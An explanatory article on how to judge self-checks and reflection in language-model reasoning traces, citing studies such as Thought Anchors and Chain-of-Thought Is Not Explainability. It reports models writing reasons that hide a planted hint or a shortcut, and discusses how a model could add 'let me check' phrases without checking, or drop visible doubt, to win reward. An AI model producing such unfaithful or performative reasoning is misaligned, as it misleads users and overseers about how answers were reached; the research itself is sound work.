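In one example, the model finds that a figure with an area of 288 can't fit inside a triangle with an area of 81. It traces the error to the triangle's coordinates, which it took from code that only draws the diagram and uses a different scale. It then starts again without those coordinates. A reader can verify each step, and identifying the cause helps the model avoid the same mistake in its next attempt.

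This kind of reflection was rare. Most checks after a first answer were only self-monitoring that repeated earlier work. These checks led DeepSeek-R1 to correct only five wrong answers, all by changing the answer's format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Self-monitoring was more effective in MiniMax-M2, a newer model, so these failures may not apply to current models.

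The researchers then took 62 wrong answers that the models had failed to correct and prompted the models to reflect more fully, with instructions and examples of the other three kinds of reflection. The models corrected 43 of them. Because every answer in the experiment was wrong, the result doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would lead models to change to wrong ones. It also doesn't show which kind of reflection helped.

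Two invented traces show how to apply these distinctions. The problem is how many posts a straight 60-metre fence needs, with a post every 5 metres and one at each end. The markers are in bold.

> 60 divided by 5 is 12. That makes 12 posts. **Wait**, **let me check**. **I think** dividing by 5 is right, **because** the posts are 5 metres apart. 60 divided by 5 is 12. The answer is 12.

> 60 divided by 5 is 12. That makes 12 posts. **Wait**, **let me check** with a 10-metre fence. It has posts at 0, 5 and 10 metres, which is 3 posts. Dividing 10 by 5 gives 2. **I think** I missed one **because** I counted the gaps. The answer is 13.

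Each trace has the same four markers, so a word count can't separate them.

| Question about the check | Trace ending in 12 | Trace ending in 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it use a different method or new information? | No, it repeats the division | Yes, it counts the posts on a shorter fence |
| Could it have failed? | Only if the division was wrong | Yes, and it did |
| Does it name the cause of an error? | No | Yes, it counted gaps instead of posts |
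| Does the answer depend on it? | Probably not | Probably, because 12 becomes 13 |

A check can also be real when it finds nothing wrong. Suppose the fence forms a closed loop around a pond, so 12 posts is correct. The model tries a 10-metre loop, counts two posts and finds that the division also gives two. The answer stays at 12, but the check used another method and would have exposed a miscount. Someone reading a successful check should therefore ask mainly what error it could have caught.

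Repetition can be useful. Chen, Wu and colleagues report that models went back over earlier information more often in traces that ended correctly. In one failed trace, the model wrote down two conditions that a solution had to meet, then dealt with only the first. Restating both might have prevented the mistake, although it wouldn't have tested whether either condition was right.

Readers can also look for claims that a model accepts without support. In another failed trace, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned "references I found", accepted a formula from them "for now" and settled on an answer partly because of the time it had spent. Guesses and analogies tended to come later in failed traces than in successful ones. A late guess may mean that earlier approaches failed, so readers should check whether the model later justified it.

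These questions help a reader judge the written argument, but not how the model produced it, since the model could have recalled even the second trace from memory.

### Rerunning a single step

Whether an answer depends on a step is something researchers can test by running the model again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a trace just before a sentence and had the model complete it 100 times. They then did the same with the sentence left in and compared the final answers. When a new run began with a sentence that meant much the same as the original, they left it out, because it couldn't show what happens without that idea. They measured the sentence's importance as

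Σ pₐ log(pₐ / qₐ)

where pₐ is the share of runs that end in answer a without the sentence, and qₐ is the share with it. Suppose 40% of runs give 19 and 60% give 20 without a sentence, and 90% give 19 and 10% give 20 with it. The importance is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. If the sentence made no difference, it would be 0.

In 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including ones that backtracked, mattered more on average than calculations did. This is probably because once a trace includes a plan to convert a number, the model carries out the conversion in almost every run.

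One trace contains a real check. The model was asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five hexadecimal digits, which makes 20. It then wrote that it would convert the number to decimal, and that sentence sharply raised its chance of ending with the right answer. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model pointed out the conflict, checked its arithmetic and explained that the first count was too high because 6 is 0110 in binary and the zero at the start of the whole number doesn't count.

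The decision to convert looked unimportant when the researchers made the model answer immediately, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet. The experiments that located the point where an answer settles also relied on forced answers, so they may place that point at the calculation even when the decisive step was an earlier change of plan.

Rerunning a step can still underestimate its importance. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a model often writes a removed idea again later in the trace. If the decimal conversion reappears three sentences later, removing its first mention will hardly change the answer. The study therefore also measures how often researchers must intervene to keep an idea out, and what happens when it is absent from the whole trace.

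Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure whether a step makes the model's eventual answer more or less likely:

A = Q − V

One way to measure a reasoning step's effect is to compare how often new runs reach a given answer when they continue from the text before the step and when they continue from the text that includes it. In one solution to a geometry problem, the check "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." had no effect. Another check, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A.", raised the share of runs reaching the answer from about 52% to 94%.

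Du and colleagues say that the two checks look equally important from their text. But one mentions only that there may be a mistake somewhere, while the other includes a specific possible cause. A reader who looked for named causes would have picked the check that mattered. However, this is only one pair of checks, and a specific suspicion can easily be wrong.

Their larger experiment shows how hard it is to find important steps by reading. They had language models rate every step in traces from a small Qwen model, in which only about 2% of steps had a clear effect on the answer. Even the best model without special training scored far below the limit set by random variation in the measurements. They then trained models for the task and looked at the 0.5% of steps those models rated most important. On new problems from the same tests, 55% to 60% of these steps actually mattered in traces with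 wrong answers, but only 8% to 16% did in traces with right ones. This gap may be partly because models often invent a wrong answer in the last step, where it is easy to spot.

A step can score zero and still be necessary. If a model always works out part of a logic puzzle correctly, including that step won't change its chance of solving the puzzle, even though the solution may depend on it. A check that confirms a right answer can score zero for a similar reason.

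### Summaries and rewarded words

Many users never see a model's full reasoning trace. Palod and colleagues write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries. A summary can leave out the hedges and false starts, or reduce a check to "I verified the result", so the reader can't tell whether the model tried another method or repeated the same calculation.

In the experiment with high school graduates, people who saw summaries accepted right answers, and wrong ones, about as often as people who saw no supporting text. GPT-4o-mini wrote those summaries, so the companies' own summaries may work better. A summary can still contain an argument worth checking, but it is poor evidence of how often a model hesitated or whether its checks were real.

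Training can also make markers less informative if it rewards the words themselves. Suppose "wait" follows 74% of a model's errors and 25% of its correct steps, a likelihood ratio of about 3. If developers rewarded every "wait", the model might write it after 95% of errors and 90% of correct steps. The ratio would fall to 1.06, and the word would barely help a reader find mistakes, even if the model's reasoning were as good as before.

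Rewarding correct answers doesn't have to make reflective words less informative. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning for correct answers made "wait" more common and also a slightly better sign of an error. The greater risk comes from training a model to please readers who favour reflective text. If a judge preferred answers containing "let me check", a model could earn more reward by adding the phrase than by checking. If an overseer penalised visible doubt, the model could learn to leave it out. In either case, the words would reflect the reader's preferences, as with the politicians who simplify their speeches before an election.

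A reward for describing specific checks would be harder for a model to exploit, because a reader could test whether the described method gives the stated result. But the model could still learn to write impressive checks of steps that were never in doubt.

### Can a trace explain an answer?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody should treat a trace as an explanation of a model's answer without further evidence. They set four conditions for a trace to explain an answer faithfully: its steps must make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion must really depend on those steps, the trace must include every important cause, and its reasoning must be sound.

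They describe three ways in which traces fall short:

- A model can invent reasons for an answer it chose on other grounds. When researchers put an answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.
- A model can correct an error without mentioning it. For example, it might give the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later use the correct value, 13.
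- A model can use a shortcut that it leaves out. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku partly used stored patterns for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had worked, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

Du and colleagues found a related effect when they told a small Qwen model that an expert favoured a certain answer to a moral question. The share of responses with at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but the hint had usually settled the answer already.

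Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers about written reasoning and estimate that 21.7% rely on that reasoning to reveal how a model reached its answer. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so. A language model classified the papers from excerpts, so the exact shares are uncertain. A doctor who reads convincing reasoning from a medical AI might check the symptoms it mentions for errors when the model had relied on something else.

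Barez and colleagues accept that a trace can leave things out and still be informative. They don't require a trace to describe every internal computation, and they recommend that people keep using traces for communication and monitoring. They also mention other researchers' warning that tests with planted answers can overstate how unfaithful traces are. Du and colleagues add, citing earlier work, that traces tend to be more faithful when a model needs the written steps to solve the task.

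How much a trace can be trusted also depends on which of the three failures the reader is worried about. A careful reader can notice that a side of 16 has become 13. To find out whether a hint determined the answer, someone would have to remove it and run the model again. A shortcut may leave no sign in the text, and then only studying the model's internal activity could reveal it. The written method for adding 36 and 59 doesn't accurately describe how the model found the answer, but a reader could still use it to confirm that the answer is 95.
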